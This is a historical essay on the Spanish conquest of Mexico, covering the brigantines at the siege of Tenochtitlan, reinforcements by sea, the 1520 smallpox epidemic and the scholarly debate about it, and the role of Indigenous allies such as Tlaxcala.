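Cortés took command of the fleet himself, although his leading officers formally asked him to go with the land forces, which they thought faced more danger. On 31 May he sailed from Texcoco while Gonzalo de Sandoval, one of his captains, attacked Iztapalapa, on the southern shore. On the way he landed 150 men on a steep, fortified island, and his force killed everyone there except the women and children. Twenty-five Spaniards were wounded.

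Smoke signals had warned the city, and a fleet of canoes came out. Cortés estimated more than 500; Mira Caballos gives 2,000. Cortés ordered his captains to stay still, hoping that the Mexica would think he was afraid and attack. The canoes stopped about two bowshots away. When a wind rose from the land behind the Spaniards, he ordered the brigantines to sail straight through the canoes. The brigantines broke up or overturned a great many and chased the rest for about three leagues, until they took shelter among the houses of Tenochtitlan.

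A canoe had no defence against a heavier vessel moving under sail, and its crew could not easily climb the high sides. The wind mattered too, because in a calm thirteen boats with twelve rowers each would have had trouble catching hundreds of canoes. The Spaniards at Coyoacan, at the end of the southern causeway, could see the battle, so the captains of the land forces did not have to rely on Cortés's account of the victory. The troops there began advancing along the causeway before the battle ended.

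That evening Cortés landed with thirty men and took Xoloc, a small fort where two branches of the southern causeway met. He had meant to go on to Coyoacan but made the fort his headquarters instead. He brought three heavy guns ashore, but a careless gunner blew up all the powder with the first shot, so a brigantine had to fetch more from Sandoval. At midnight the Mexica, who rarely attacked at night, attacked by land and water. The guns on the brigantines helped drive them off.

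At first the ships could protect only one side of the causeway, and men in canoes on the other side kept shooting at the Spaniards. Cortés had his men cut an opening through the road and sent four brigantines across, after which canoes could not come near the causeway on either side. When defenders held a breastwork (a chest-high wall of earth) behind a gap, the brigantines could shoot at them from the flanks or land men behind them. At one gap, two of the brigantines served as a bridge for the infantry. The army had lacked this naval support on the Noche Triste.

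### Water, food and rubble

The land forces had begun the siege a few days before the battle on the lake. Díaz, whom Daniel follows, described nine companies of about fifty men, grouped in three divisions. Pedro de Alvarado commanded the division at Tacuba, Cristóbal de Olid the one at Coyoacan, and Sandoval the third. Twenty horsemen and some marksmen fought their way to the spring that fed the city's aqueduct and broke the pipes. The lake around the city was salty, so the defenders had to rely on wells, water brought in by canoe, and rain, which was plentiful that summer.

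In the first days, Alvarado could see people coming and going by the northern causeway. Cortés wrote that he would have been glad to see them leave, because he could beat them more easily on the mainland than in what he called their great fortress on the water. He still closed the road to stop supplies, and sent Sandoval to camp at the end of it. He kept seven brigantines with his own division and gave three each to Alvarado and Sandoval, with orders to cruise day and night. The ships captured canoes and prisoners daily.

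Some food still reached Tenochtitlan because the towns on the freshwater lakes to the south supported the Mexica. When those towns changed sides in June, the city lost fresh water and food, and Cortés gained canoes, fish, fruit and labourers. Francis MacNutt, who edited Cortés's letters in 1908, thought this defection turned scarcity into hunger.

In a typical assault, the Spaniards and their allies left camp after mass, fought their way up a street or causeway, and filled each gap with stones and adobe bricks so that the horsemen could cross. At dusk they retreated, pursued by the Mexica, who dug the gaps out again overnight. One day, ten thousand allied workers took until evening to fill them. The next day Cortés set out early, but his men still fought from eight in the morning until one in the afternoon to retake two crossings, and used up almost all their ammunition.

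Cortés expected the king to ask why he did not hold the ground he had taken. He explained that a camp inside the city would have had to fight off attacks at every hour, and that his men were too tired after a day's fighting to guard the bridges at night. Alvarado did post night guards but found the strain unbearable, so he moved his whole camp further up the causeway.

Defenders threw stones at the Spaniards from the roofs, as they had in June 1520, so at first Cortés burned the houses along his route. Later he decided to demolish the city as he advanced and fill the canals with rubble that the Mexica could not easily clear.

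### What the Mexica did about it

The Mexica found ways to counter the brigantines fairly quickly. They drove sharpened stakes into the lake bed in the shallows and fixed wooden screens to their canoes to stop bolts and bullets. In one ambush they hid thirty large canoes among reeds, planted stakes in front of them, and sent out a few small boats that looked like supply canoes. The brigantines that chased them stuck on the stakes. One captain, Juan Portillo, was killed, and another, Pedro Barba, died of his wounds. MacNutt, drawing on several chroniclers, says the Mexica also carried off a vessel. Mira Caballos wonders why they did not add it to their fleet. They had little time to learn to sail it, and Cortés soon laid an ambush of his own in which they lost many canoes.

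Late in June Alvarado crossed a water-filled gap, sixty paces wide and nearly three metres deep, before his men had filled it in. Only forty or fifty Spaniards and some allies got over, without horsemen, and the Mexica drove them back into the water. Cortés admitted that three or four men were captured and sacrificed. MacNutt's sources give the number as five and describe the attack as a disaster.

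Cortés then gave in to his men, who had been fighting for more than twenty days and wanted to storm the market-place of Tlatelolco and finish the war. He sent three columns by separate streets, with strict orders to fill every gap before going further. The column under Julián de Alderete, the royal treasurer, left one badly filled. When the Mexica counter-attacked, the fleeing men fell into it, and Cortés was nearly captured trying to pull them out. Mira Caballos writes of up to sixty Spaniards taken in a single ambush. MacNutt cites a figure of 53, with four horses, and places it on an earlier day, but it probably belongs to this defeat.

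These losses were far heavier than those of the field battles. Cortés claimed that he lost no Spaniards during one long day in the city when the Mexica routed his men and forced them to abandon a gun. MacNutt found that incredible. The losses that he and Mira Caballos report for the first weeks of the siege add up to about ninety Spaniards dead or captured, a tenth of the army, if the figures are accurate and do not overlap.

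### How the defenders died

Nobody counted the Mexica dead, and the surviving figures don't separate the causes of death. In the last part of his third letter, Cortés attributed more than 50,000 deaths to hunger, salt water and the stench of corpses, a total that combines starvation, thirst and disease. He also claimed that his army killed or captured more than 40,000 people in one day near the end of the siege, without separating the dead from the prisoners. Both are round numbers from a commander who had an interest in making his victory look large, and he could not have counted the bodies inside the city.

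The order of events is clearer than the number of deaths. Smallpox had passed through the city in late 1520, so most of the illness during the siege probably came from bad water, crowding and hunger. Combat killed warriors steadily from the end of May. Hunger began to weaken the city after the lake towns defected in June, and by August the defenders had little food or clean water and held only a corner of the island. Many of those killed in the final assaults were starving, so assigning each death to a single cause would be misleading.

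At the end of the siege, the brigantines attacked from the water while the army attacked by land. In *Cortes Begs Mexicas to Surrender* (2004), an extract from the same letter, Cortés describes bringing up the heavy guns and arranging for both forces to move at the sound of a musket shot. Cuauhtémoc tried to escape by canoe, but García Holguín, captain of one of the brigantines, caught him.

### Did the ships decide the siege?

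Gardiner argued that the brigantines decided the siege. His publisher's description says that the use of ships "brought about the fall" of the city and so of all Mexico, and he named a chapter after Cortés's remark that the brigantines were the key of the whole war. His argument is strong. Tenochtitlan depended on supplies brought by canoe, and its warriors used canoes to attack the flanks of any army on a causeway. An army needed ships to control the lake and safely starve or attack the city. Cortés had told the Tlaxcalans before he set out that the city could not be taken without the brigantines, and he later wrote that only the brigantines' help had let him capture one fortified bridge without loss.

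Cortés commanded the fleet and so had an interest in stressing its importance. Ross Hassig gives the main credit to the land forces. Mira Caballos calls the dispute pointless because neither the land attack nor the water attack could have succeeded without the other, though he names the fleet and the Indigenous alliances as the two decisive elements.

Those alliances are the main difficulty for Gardiner's view. Tlaxcalans carried the ships over the mountains, and people from the Texcoco region dug the canal. The brigantines also could not seal off a city supplied by thousands of canoes, because there were too few of them and they were too large for many of the canals. Cortés wrote that on one day about 3,000 allied canoes went in with his seven brigantines, although the figure in his account of the market-place attack is only a little over 300. Mira Caballos, following Gardiner, thinks several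 thousand canoes from Texcoco had already fought beside the brigantines on 31 May, under a prince named Ixtlilxochitl, though Cortés did not mention them in his account of that battle. A later chronicler of the same family, also called Ixtlilxochitl, complained that Cortés had left the prince's services out of his letters. The chronicler was defending his ancestors' claims, but Cortés had as good a reason to claim credit for the victory himself.

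The ships also helped to win over some of the allies. By Cortés's account, the southern lake towns joined him because they saw him winning every day, and they brought their canoes. The Tlaxcalans, despite all their warriors, had fought the Mexica for generations without threatening the lake shore, let alone the island. The fleet, which the allies had made possible, gave them a way into the city. Comparing the siege with the Noche Triste does not settle how much the ships and the allies each contributed, because between June 1520 and May 1521 Cortés had gained ships, a much larger alliance and control of the surrounding towns, and the Mexica had been through an epidemic.

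Gardiner also gave great weight to the luck of having López in the army. Mira Caballos disagrees, pointing out that López was one of many shipwrights from Seville and that other expeditions had men like him. After Hernando de Soto's march through Florida and beyond, a Genoese carpenter led the building of seven boats that carried the survivors down to the sea and along the coast to Mexico. If Mira Caballos is right, the advantage came from the ordinary skills of a seafaring society, which almost any Spanish expedition could draw on.

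### Men and supplies from across the sea

Ocean-going ships also let Cortés replace the men he lost, an advantage that did not depend on Tenochtitlan's position in a lake. Narváez's men roughly tripled his force in May 1520, and without them the Noche Triste would probably have left him too few soldiers to fight at Otumba.

After the retreat, more ships arrived. Two came from Velázquez in Cuba, who assumed Narváez had won. Others belonged to Francisco de Garay, the governor of Jamaica, whose men had tried to settle on the Pánuco river to the north and been beaten by its people. One of his ships brought about thirty men and another about 120, with some fifteen horses. A merchant who had heard there was a market for weapons brought a shipload, and Cortés bought the cargo and the ship and recruited the crew.

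According to the musters, Cortés's army grew by about 250 Spaniards between December 1520 and April 1521, and its number of horses more than doubled, even though he was fighting around the lakes and losing men. Nearly all of the increase must have come by sea. He had also sent money to Hispaniola for horses and weapons, but three of his ships were lost and the request went out late.

Cortés could make these gains only because Spanish ports in the Caribbean kept sending ships towards Mexico, for their own reasons and often against his interests. He was also good at talking other men's soldiers into joining him, and HistoryNet credits the gains to his genius for turning adversity to advantage. *Burying the White Gods* counts ships and navigation tools, along with steel and horses, in the technology that gave the Spaniards their advantage. Ships also let the Spaniards recover from defeats. After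 Hernández de Córdoba lost at Champotón and Garay's men lost on the Pánuco, new expeditions followed, and the survivors of the Pánuco defeat ended up besieging Tenochtitlan.

Pizarro also relied on reinforcements by sea. Most of the men who joined him between Cajamarca and the march to Cuzco came from Panama with his partner Almagro. When Manco Inca rose in 1536, Pizarro wrote from Lima to other Spanish governors, and ships brought men, horses and weapons from Panama, the Caribbean and Mexico over the following months. Most of this help came after Kisu Yupanki's death had ended the siege of Lima, but it allowed Pizarro to send new columns into the highlands to replace those Kisu had destroyed.

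The defenders could not bring in reinforcements and supplies by sea as the Spanish did. The Mexica drew their soldiers and food from the towns around them, and as those towns changed sides, those resources went to the Spanish side. In the Andes, Manco Inca could still raise large armies, but he could get horses and steel only by capturing them.

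## Epidemics and their effect on the fighting

The fleet that carried Narváez's soldiers to Mexico in the spring of 1520 also carried smallpox. People who survive smallpox are usually immune for life, and nearly everyone in Spain caught it in childhood, so most of Cortés's men were probably safe from it. Because the disease was new to central Mexico, nobody there was immune, and parents, children, warriors and rulers fell ill within weeks of one another.

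The historian Alfred Crosby made epidemics a leading explanation of the conquest in a 1967 article. He later wrote about "virgin soil" epidemics, which strike people with no earlier experience of a disease. William McNeill, in *Plagues and Peoples* (1976), used smallpox to explain how fewer than six hundred Spaniards could bring down an empire of millions. He thought it had stopped the Mexica from finishing off Cortés after the Noche Triste, and that a sickness that killed Indigenous people and spared Spaniards must have looked to both sides like divine favour. The historian Robert McCaa makes the most detailed case from the documents in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1995), which compares the Spanish chronicles with annals that Nahuas wrote in their own language.

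The strongest case for the importance of disease in the conquest of Mexico begins in July 1520, when Cortés's army was in ruins and the Mexica had a capable ruler. By the following spring, smallpox had killed that ruler and perhaps a quarter of the population, and Cortés was choosing new lords for towns whose old ones had died. The epidemic did the Spaniards almost no harm. The Mexica found partly effective ways to counter horses, guns and brigantines, but they had no time to find any against smallpox. Later in the century, Indigenous families learned ways of caring for the sick that saved many lives.

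### From the coast to Tenochtitlan

The earliest report of the epidemic comes from Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, a royal judge who sailed with Narváez and fell out with him. On 30 August 1520 he wrote to the king that the fleet had found very few people on Cozumel, an island off Yucatán. He attributed this to smallpox, which the islanders had caught from Cuban Indians serving with the Spaniards. The disease then broke out on the mainland around Cempoala, a Totonac town near Vera Cruz, and did great harm. Most later chroniclers blamed the outbreak on an African slave in Narváez's company. Ayllón was an eyewitness and wrote within months, so his account is the safer one, though both could be true.

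Smallpox took from May to September to travel the 150 miles to Tepeaca and Tlaxcala, and it reached Tenochtitlan in September or October. *Demographic catastrophe and its causes*, an outline history of the disease in Latin America, contrasts this slow progress with the common claim that smallpox "raged across the continent". The slow pace is to be expected, because people who catch smallpox feel well but are not infectious for about twelve days, and once they can infect others they are usually too ill to walk far.

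The old men who spoke to Sahagún's assistants for the Florentine Codex remembered that the sickness began in the capital around the end of September and lasted sixty days. People lay in their houses covered in pustules, unable to turn over, and cried out when they moved. Many starved because nobody was well enough to look after them. Others had only scattered pustules and suffered less, though some survivors had scarred faces or lost an eye. As the city recovered, the disease moved towards Chalco, a group of towns to the south-east.

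Other sources support the old men's dates, which put the epidemic in the capital in the autumn and in Chalco around the turn of the year. According to the Nahuatl annals of Tenochtitlan, Cuitláhuac ruled for only eighty days and died of the pustules at the end of the month Quecholli, in late November or early December. Bernal Díaz recalled that the lord of Chalco died of smallpox a few days before a Spanish force arrived there early in 1521.

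### What smallpox did to the Mexica war effort

Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, who fought in the siege, told the crown in the early 1540s that more than a quarter of the people had died in the epidemic. He added that the dead included many warriors, captains and lords whom the Spaniards would otherwise have had to fight, and that this had hastened the end of the war. His testimony carries some weight because he was asking for a reward and had little to gain by crediting an epidemic with part of his victory. But he was writing twenty years later, saw the deaths as a miracle, and cannot have counted them.

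Smallpox also put survivors out of action for a time. Díaz wrote that the Spaniards entered Texcoco unopposed at the turn of the year partly because many warriors were still too weak to fight. The old men of the Florentine Codex also said that the disease had greatly weakened the Mexica warriors. Most survivors must have recovered before the siege began at the end of May 1521, about six months after the epidemic ended in the city, so by then only the deaths still affected the fighting. Tenochtitlan probably still had far more men than could fight on a causeway at once, so the deaths would mainly have reduced the reserves, the relays of fresh warriors who had worn the Spaniards out in June 1520.

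The friar Motolinía, who reached Mexico in 1524, wrote that smallpox had killed mainly the poor and children, while the siege killed lords and leaders. The poor included the commoners who filled the ward companies, but the children who died in 1520 would have been too young to fight in 1521.

The epidemic killed many rulers, whatever the relative death rates of rich and poor. Chimalpahin, a Nahua historian from Chalco, listed several of that region's lords and one noblewoman among the victims, and the annals of Cuauhtitlan record two more rulers. The death of Cuitláhuac, the Mexica ruler, mattered most. A new Mexica ruler normally raided subject towns soon after his accession to show that he could enforce their obedience. McCaa points out that Cuitláhuac's successor, Cuauhtémoc, took power only weeks before Cortés returned and never had the chance. Cortés could then win over the subject towns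 one by one.

There is little sign, though, that the Mexica were badly led afterwards. In the passages translated in Virginia Tech's *Smallpox in Mexico*, Díaz describes Cuauhtémoc as a brave man of about twenty-five whom his own people feared. Cuauhtémoc sent messengers to warn the towns, posted garrisons, gave gold jewels to some lords and excused others from tribute. He then defended the city throughout the siege. He presumably gave up the tribute to secure loyalty that he had no time to enforce.

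At Chalco the deaths helped Cortés directly. The dying lord told his chiefs to take his two sons to Cortés so that he could install them as rulers. Gonzalo de Sandoval beat the Mexica nearby and escorted the sons to Texcoco. Cortés gave the elder more than half of the subject towns and the younger the rest. Díaz reports that the dying lord also cited an ancestral prophecy about bearded men from the sunrise, which sounds like a later embellishment. The people of Chalco had already been asking for help against the Mexica garrisons, so the lord's death probably hurried a change of sides that was already coming. Cortés wrote that many other towns asked him to name successors to lords who had died. He had no authority to appoint rulers and needed the king to approve his appointments, so he may have exaggerated the towns' eagerness.

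The epidemic's effect on the food supply is uncertain. Motolinía wrote that everyone fell ill at once and nobody was left to make bread. The disease struck Tenochtitlan in autumn, when highland farmers harvest maize, so it may have reduced the next year's stores. That is a guess, and the blockade is enough to explain the hunger during the siege.

The Mexica could not replace the people they lost. The city surrendered little more than eight months after the epidemic there ended, and boys took years to become warriors. Cortés, meanwhile, was still getting men by sea.

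### A mild attack or a catastrophe?

The historian Francis Brooks argued in 1993 that the epidemic in Mexico was only "a mild attack of smallpox" of the kind Europeans knew, with some suffering and some deaths. In his view, the stories of mass death went back to the *Historia* attributed to Motolinía, which compares the disasters of the conquest with the ten plagues of Egypt. López de Gómara had copied Motolinía and Díaz had copied López de Gómara, so the three accounts were not independent. He thought even the African slave who supposedly brought the disease was a biblical embellishment. McCaa, in *¿Fue el siglo XVI una catástrofe demográfica para México?*, names Ángel Rosenblat, William Sanders and Enrique Florescano as earlier scholars who had played down the epidemic or left it out of their lists of the century's great epidemics.

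McCaa writes that he was at first somewhat sympathetic to Brooks but lost that sympathy while checking the sources. Two of them, Ayllón's report of August 1520 and Cortés's letter to the king of May 1522, are too early to have drawn on Motolinía. Cortés wrote that many lords were dying of smallpox, and that it had struck these lands as it had struck the islands. Brooks left out the comparison with the islands, which matters because disease and Spanish mistreatment had by then nearly wiped out the people of the Caribbean.

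Díaz and López de Gómara also knew things that Motolinía did not report. Motolinía tells one story about smallpox, López de Gómara three and Díaz five. A table that goes with McCaa's paper, *Smallpox Anecdotes in Motolinía, Gómara and Díaz*, compares them in detail. Only López de Gómara describes families catching the disease because they slept and ate together, and only Díaz mentions the weakened warriors around the lake. Díaz was at Cempoala in May 1520 and in Tlaxcala later that year, so he had ample opportunity to see smallpox himself.

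The *Historia* is a poor source. The Mexican historian Edmundo O'Gorman argued that somebody ignorant of Nahuatl, probably in Spain, had hastily abridged it from Motolinía's longer *Memoriales*. According to the *Memoriales*, half the people died in some provinces and a little less in others, but in the *Historia* more than half died in most provinces. The *Memoriales* also explains at length how the plagues of Mexico differed from those of Egypt, which weakens the accusation that Motolinía invented the resemblance.

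Brooks also wrote that no source gave smallpox as the cause of Cuitláhuac's death, and he dated the death to the end of August or September. If he were right, Cuitláhuac would have died before the disease reached the city or just as it arrived. McCaa cites the annals of Tenochtitlan, which give smallpox as the cause and a later date than Brooks's. Their picture of the shrouded corpse has small globes around it, a sign for smallpox. He also cites Chimalpahin, López de Gómara, Díaz and Peter Martyr, a chronicler at the Spanish court who died in 1526. None of them can have taken the story from Motolinía, who never mentioned Cuitláhuac. Only Díaz's account fits an earlier death better, because it has Cuauhtémoc already in power when news came of the Spanish victories around Tepeaca, but Díaz was writing forty years later and may have confused the two reigns.

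Brooks and McCaa both reject the claim that half of the whole country's population died. Brooks also rejected a third, and offered only the comparison with Europe. McCaa thinks the figure was between a tenth and a half, "perhaps near the mid-point", which would be about 30 per cent. The outline history gives a range of a fifth to a half, but only for the capital.

A death toll of 30 per cent of the population is high but possible. According to allAfrica's *Can an Ancient Virus Be Brought Back to Life?*, the severe form of smallpox killed around 30 per cent of those infected. To kill 30 per cent of a whole population, it would have had to infect almost everyone or kill more of the sick than usual. McCaa gives reasons to expect both. In sixteenth-century Spain smallpox was a disease of children, and apparently a mild one, whereas in Mexico it struck people of all ages. If children made up a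 third of the population, the death rate would be three times the European one even if the disease were no worse for each patient.

The sick also had nobody to nurse them, and a lack of care can matter more than the virus. During an outbreak among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898–99, 421 infected people accepted care and 24 of them (about 6 per cent) died. In a group about half that size that refused care, 163 (about 74 per cent) died. The groups may have differed in other ways, but probably not enough to explain so large a gap. Sixteenth-century Spaniards knew from their medical manuals to give patients water, broth and clean coverings. The Mexica did not know the disease, and no living Spaniards remained in their city.

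Genes may have played a part too. The epidemiologist Francis Black suggested that a virus grows more dangerous when it passes between genetically similar people, and that Indigenous Americans are unusually similar. David Jones points out that Crosby gave genes a small role. Crosby stressed the lack of childhood exposure, poor food and the chaos of colonisation, which later writers reduced to the claim that Indigenous people had "no immunity".

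McCaa's case that the smallpox epidemic of 1520 was severe is much stronger than the case that it was mild. The disease killed rulers in many towns, and annalists who normally recorded only the chief events of a year recorded it. The chronicle of Tecamachalco, near Tepeaca, mentions smallpox for 1520 but not the war. McCaa cannot show that a quarter or a third of the people died, because nobody counted, and the worse epidemic of 1545 may have affected how men who wrote after it remembered 1520.

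### Before and after the epidemic

Smallpox cannot explain anything that happened before it reached the people Cortés was fighting. The table shows how far the disease had spread by each of the main events of the war, and includes the Spanish defeat at Champotón two years earlier.

| Date | Event | Result for the Spaniards | Had smallpox reached their opponents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1517 | Champotón | Defeat | No |
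| March 1519 | Cintla | Victory | No |
| September 1519 | War with Tlaxcala | Victories, then alliance | No |
| November 1519 | Entry into Tenochtitlan | Moctezuma let them in | No |
| June 1520 | Fighting in the city and the Noche Triste | Heavy defeat | No |
| July 1520 | Otumba | Victory | No |
| August–September 1520 | Campaign around Tepeaca | Victory | Arriving |
| December 1520–January 1521 | Occupation of Texcoco | No resistance | Yes, a few months before |
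| Spring 1521 | Xochimilco | Cortés nearly captured | Yes |
| June 1521 | Attack on the market-place | Defeat, with dozens captured | Yes |
| August 1521 | Fall of Tenochtitlan | Victory | Yes |

The Spaniards won battles on open ground, allied with the Tlaxcalans and entered the Mexica capital without any help from disease. Nor can disease explain why the Mexica let Cortés escape in July 1520, as McNeill argued, because smallpox was still two or three months away from their city. In the meantime, the Mexica were trying to finish the war by diplomacy, urging other states, including Tlaxcala, to turn on the Spaniards.

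The argument that disease helped the Spanish therefore applies to the siege of Tenochtitlan. As with the ships, the effect of disease is hard to separate from that of other changes, because the brigantines, the larger alliance and the epidemic all came between the Noche Triste and the siege.

The Mexica could still win battles after the epidemic. They drove the Spaniards back from the marketplace of Tlatelolco, inflicting the worst Spanish losses of the siege. However many people smallpox had killed, the Mexica could still plan and carry out a counter-attack.

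### Did Tlaxcala suffer as much?

Smallpox struck Cortés's Indigenous allies as well as his enemies. It reached Tlaxcala at about the same time as Tenochtitlan, or a little before, and killed Maxixcatzin, the first highland ruler to take Cortés's side. Diego Muñoz Camargo, a Tlaxcalan chronicler writing in the 1580s, inferred that the 1520 epidemic must have been the largest of the province's three great epidemics because the population was larger then. He had no count, but nothing in the sources suggests that the epidemic was mild in Tlaxcala.

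If smallpox killed the same share of the Mexica and of Spain's Indigenous allies, it barely changed the balance of numbers. Suppose 100,000 allied warriors and 900 Spaniards faced 100,000 Mexica, and smallpox killed a quarter of each Indigenous army and no Spaniards. The Spanish side would have been 0.9 per cent larger than the Mexica side before the epidemic and 1.2 per cent larger after it. Even if each Spaniard counted as twenty warriors, the Spanish side's lead would have grown only from 18 to 24 per cent. The real armies were not equal, but whatever their starting numbers, an epidemic that kills the same share of both Indigenous armies changes the balance only through the immune Spaniards, who were very few.

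Tlaxcala had several lords, and when disease killed one, the others kept the alliance with Cortés going. Maxixcatzin's death set off a dispute over who should succeed him, which Cortés settled in favour of a legitimate son. According to Díaz, Cortés wore black and mourned Maxixcatzin like a father. The surviving lords then offered to help cut timber for the brigantines. The Mexica empire depended much more on one ruler, whose death gave its unwilling subjects a reason to wait and see. Disease therefore weakened the Mexica hold on other towns and let Cortés act as judge among his allies.

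The timing of the deaths also favoured Cortés. In the weeks after the Noche Triste, Maxixcatzin had argued against the Mexica envoys and persuaded the Tlaxcalans to stay loyal. If he had died in July instead of the autumn, the Spaniards might have had nowhere to recover. Cortés could also choose when to move, so he rested and rebuilt his army in friendly country while the epidemic passed through the highlands. He marched at the end of December, when the Mexica had been free of the disease for only a few weeks. McCaa adds that Cortés's soldiers may have nursed sick Tlaxcalans, though there is no evidence either way.

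McNeill's idea about morale has some support in the case of the Spaniards. Sahagún wrote in 1585 that they took courage from the devastation of the epidemic and believed God was with them. The idea is much less convincing for the Mexica, who fought on until they were starving, and for the Tlaxcalans, who would have had to explain why their own families were dying too.

### The death of Huayna Capac

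The Inca emperor Huayna Capac, father of Huascar and Atahualpa, died in the 1520s after campaigning on the empire's northern frontier, and his eldest son, Ninan Cuyochi, died soon afterwards. According to *Telltale DNA*, an article from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, the two deaths left a power vacuum that led to the civil war Pizarro found when he arrived. Many historians think both men died of smallpox, which had reached the Caribbean by 1518 and could have spread south between Indigenous communities ahead of any Spaniard. On this view, the bioarchaeologist Haagen Klaus told CIDRAP, the pathogen reached the Andes before Pizarro did.

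The diagnosis of Huayna Capac's illness is doubtful. The Andean chronicler Felipe Guaman Poma, quoted in Martínez Castilla's *Ao germe o que é do germe* (2020), named measles and smallpox together, and wrote that the Inca was so afraid of dying that he hid inside a rock and ordered his people to keep his death secret. Another chronicler, Polo, described measles followed by "leprosy". The Interamerican Institute's website suggests bartonellosis, a bacterial infection that sand flies carry in the Andes. It begins with a fever, sometimes with a rash, and can end in disfiguring lesions, so it would fit Polo's two stages. Outbreaks have struck labour gangs and armies on the march, and Huayna Capac commanded both. The Spaniards did not know the illness and could easily have mistaken it for smallpox. But many diseases cause fever and a rash, and the chroniclers' descriptions are too vague to choose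 between them.

The date of the epidemic in the Inca empire is also uncertain. Scott, in *Ancient Smallpox DNA Hidden in Two Chilean Mummies*, gives 1525 for the recorded outbreak on the northern frontier. CIDRAP puts the death of the Inca Huayna Capac in 1527, and PBS's *Conquistadors* website puts it in the spring of 1528. *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) questions the standard belief that smallpox killed him and emptied his empire, although McCaa has defended the view that Mexico suffered a great epidemic in 1520. The paper opens with a Spanish description of Titu Cusi in 1565, with a few smallpox marks on his face. The marks show that the disease had reached the Inca royal family by then, but not when it arrived.

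In July 2026, Macdonald's *Chilean mummies reveal a lost lineage of smallpox* reported the first smallpox DNA from early colonial South America. Researchers had tested bone from thirteen people buried at Camarones 9, a cemetery in northern Chile, and found the virus in a woman in her early thirties and a man of about twenty. The strain belonged to an extinct branch that had split from other European smallpox around 1296. This confirms that smallpox came from Europe and reached the southern Andes. However, the two people could have lived at any time between 1492 and 1631, the cemetery is some 2,000 kilometres south of Quito, and the DNA does not show that smallpox killed either of them. In 2024 the bioarchaeologist Khrystyne Tschinkel had diagnosed the disease from bone lesions in two toddlers of the Chimú, a coastal people whom the Incas had conquered. Neither find is evidence of how Huayna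 Capac died.

The cause of Huayna Capac's death matters less to the course of the war than the death itself, since any illness that killed him and his eldest son in quick succession could have led to the same struggle between Huascar and Atahualpa. The cause does affect how far the arrival of Europeans explains the division of the empire. If it was smallpox, the Spaniards had unknowingly divided the empire before they entered it, but if it was bartonellosis, Pizarro simply arrived at a lucky moment.

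An epidemic in the 1520s may well have killed a great many people, but the Incas still had enough soldiers. Atahualpa had a huge army at Cajamarca, and Manco Inca could later raise enough men to besiege two cities. The epidemic's effect on the war was political, because it left Pizarro with a rebel to capture, a losing faction to court, and provinces that were already in revolt.

### Depopulation and Spanish rule

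The epidemics that followed were worse than the first in some places. Measles struck Mexico in 1531, smallpox returned in 1538, and two great epidemics, possibly of typhus, struck in 1545 and 1576. McCaa compared ten sets of modern estimates of the Indigenous population in 1519 and 1595. Rosenblat's figures imply a fall of 22 per cent, and the others imply falls of 55 to 96 per cent, though their estimates for the whole of Mexico in 1519 range from 4.5 million to 30 million. Texcoco had surrendered to Cortés without a fight. Juan Bautista Pomar, a chronicler of the city, wrote in the 1580s that it had once had 15,000 householders and now had fewer than 600.

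Covey told CIDRAP that census data from the 1570s show the Andean population had fallen by about half in some thirty years. He blamed part of the decline on forced labour, hunger and violence, and said that such conditions also breed epidemics. Tschinkel finds it very odd that archaeologists have not found the remains of so many dead. Judges and friars in Mexico gave much the same causes for the deaths there. Francisco Ceynos, a royal judge in Mexico for more than thirty years, blamed excessive taxes and mistreatment as much as illness.

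Population loss on this scale must have made it easier for the Spanish to stay in power. A few thousand colonists had fewer people to control, and communities that had lost most of their adults would have struggled to organise a revolt. But the loss came too late to explain how Spanish rule began, since the epidemic of 1545 struck twenty-four years after the fall of Tenochtitlan.

The deaths also hurt the colonists, who lived on Indigenous labour and tribute. Sahagún said he had buried 10,000 people in Tlatelolco during the epidemic of 1545. During the next great epidemic, in 1576, he feared that no Indians would survive if it lasted another three or four months. He thought there were too few Spaniards to settle the country and that it would go back to forest and wild animals.

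## Indigenous allies

At the start of the siege of Tenochtitlan, Cortés counted about 900 Spaniards and more than 75,000 Indigenous allies. Even if he had only half that many allies, Spaniards made up less than 3 per cent of his army. Hassig (2006), in *Mexico and the Spanish conquest*, concludes that Indigenous peoples won the war against other Indigenous peoples, and that the Spaniards exploited a victory that was mostly not theirs. If he is right, historians have to explain why so many Indigenous people fought on Cortés's side and why they ended up under Spanish rule.

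### Why subject towns could change sides

The basic political unit of central Mexico was the *altepetl*, a city-state with its own ruler and a strong sense of identity. In 1428 Tenochtitlan, Texcoco and Tlacopan (which the Spaniards called Tacuba) seized power in the Valley of Mexico, and over the next ninety years they built an empire that reached both coasts. *The Aztec Empire*, an article by Matt Gardiner in a student history journal, describes how they ran it at little expense, usually by leaving local rulers in place, taking tribute from them, and keeping the main army in the centre instead of occupying the provinces. Towns obeyed because they expected that army to punish them if they did not.

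Mexica control of subject towns worked while the Mexica had no serious rival. But a subject town kept its own ruler and customs and had little loyalty to the empire, so it could change sides quickly once it stopped fearing punishment. Gardiner thinks Spanish weapons and disease broke the belief that Mexica power was unassailable, though the Totonacs had joined Cortés before the disease arrived.

The Spaniards and their allies also needed each other in battle. In *Burying the White Gods*, Camilla Townsend writes that a few hundred Spaniards became unbeatable only with thousands of Indigenous warriors behind them. Cortés reported that people in Tenochtitlan fled from his allies but would not have feared them without the Spaniards. His claim was self-serving, but Tlaxcala had never threatened the Mexica capital on its own.

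### Tlaxcala

Tlaxcala lay about 100 kilometres east of Tenochtitlan. From the 1480s the Mexica tried repeatedly to conquer it and its neighbours, and chroniclers reported thousands of casualties in battles in 1503, 1506 and 1517. Tlaxcala was outnumbered and, by Gardiner's account, did not train commoners to fight, so it could not invade, though it could defend itself. By 1519 lands subject to the Mexica surrounded it. Cortés told the king that its people went without salt and cotton because they could not leave their territory to trade for them.

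Even so, the Tlaxcalans attacked the Spaniards when they arrived. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press), the archaeologist David Carballo writes that Cortés came through a forested pass on the northern frontier early in September 1519 and met a few Otomis, a people allied with Tlaxcala. He then fought the Otomis and the main Tlaxcalan army near the towns of Tecoac and Tzompantepec. Bernal Díaz thought the Tlaxcalans took the Spaniards for friends of Moctezuma, because people who paid tribute to Moctezuma were marching with them. The suspicion was reasonable, since Cortés was also exchanging gifts and messages with Moctezuma.

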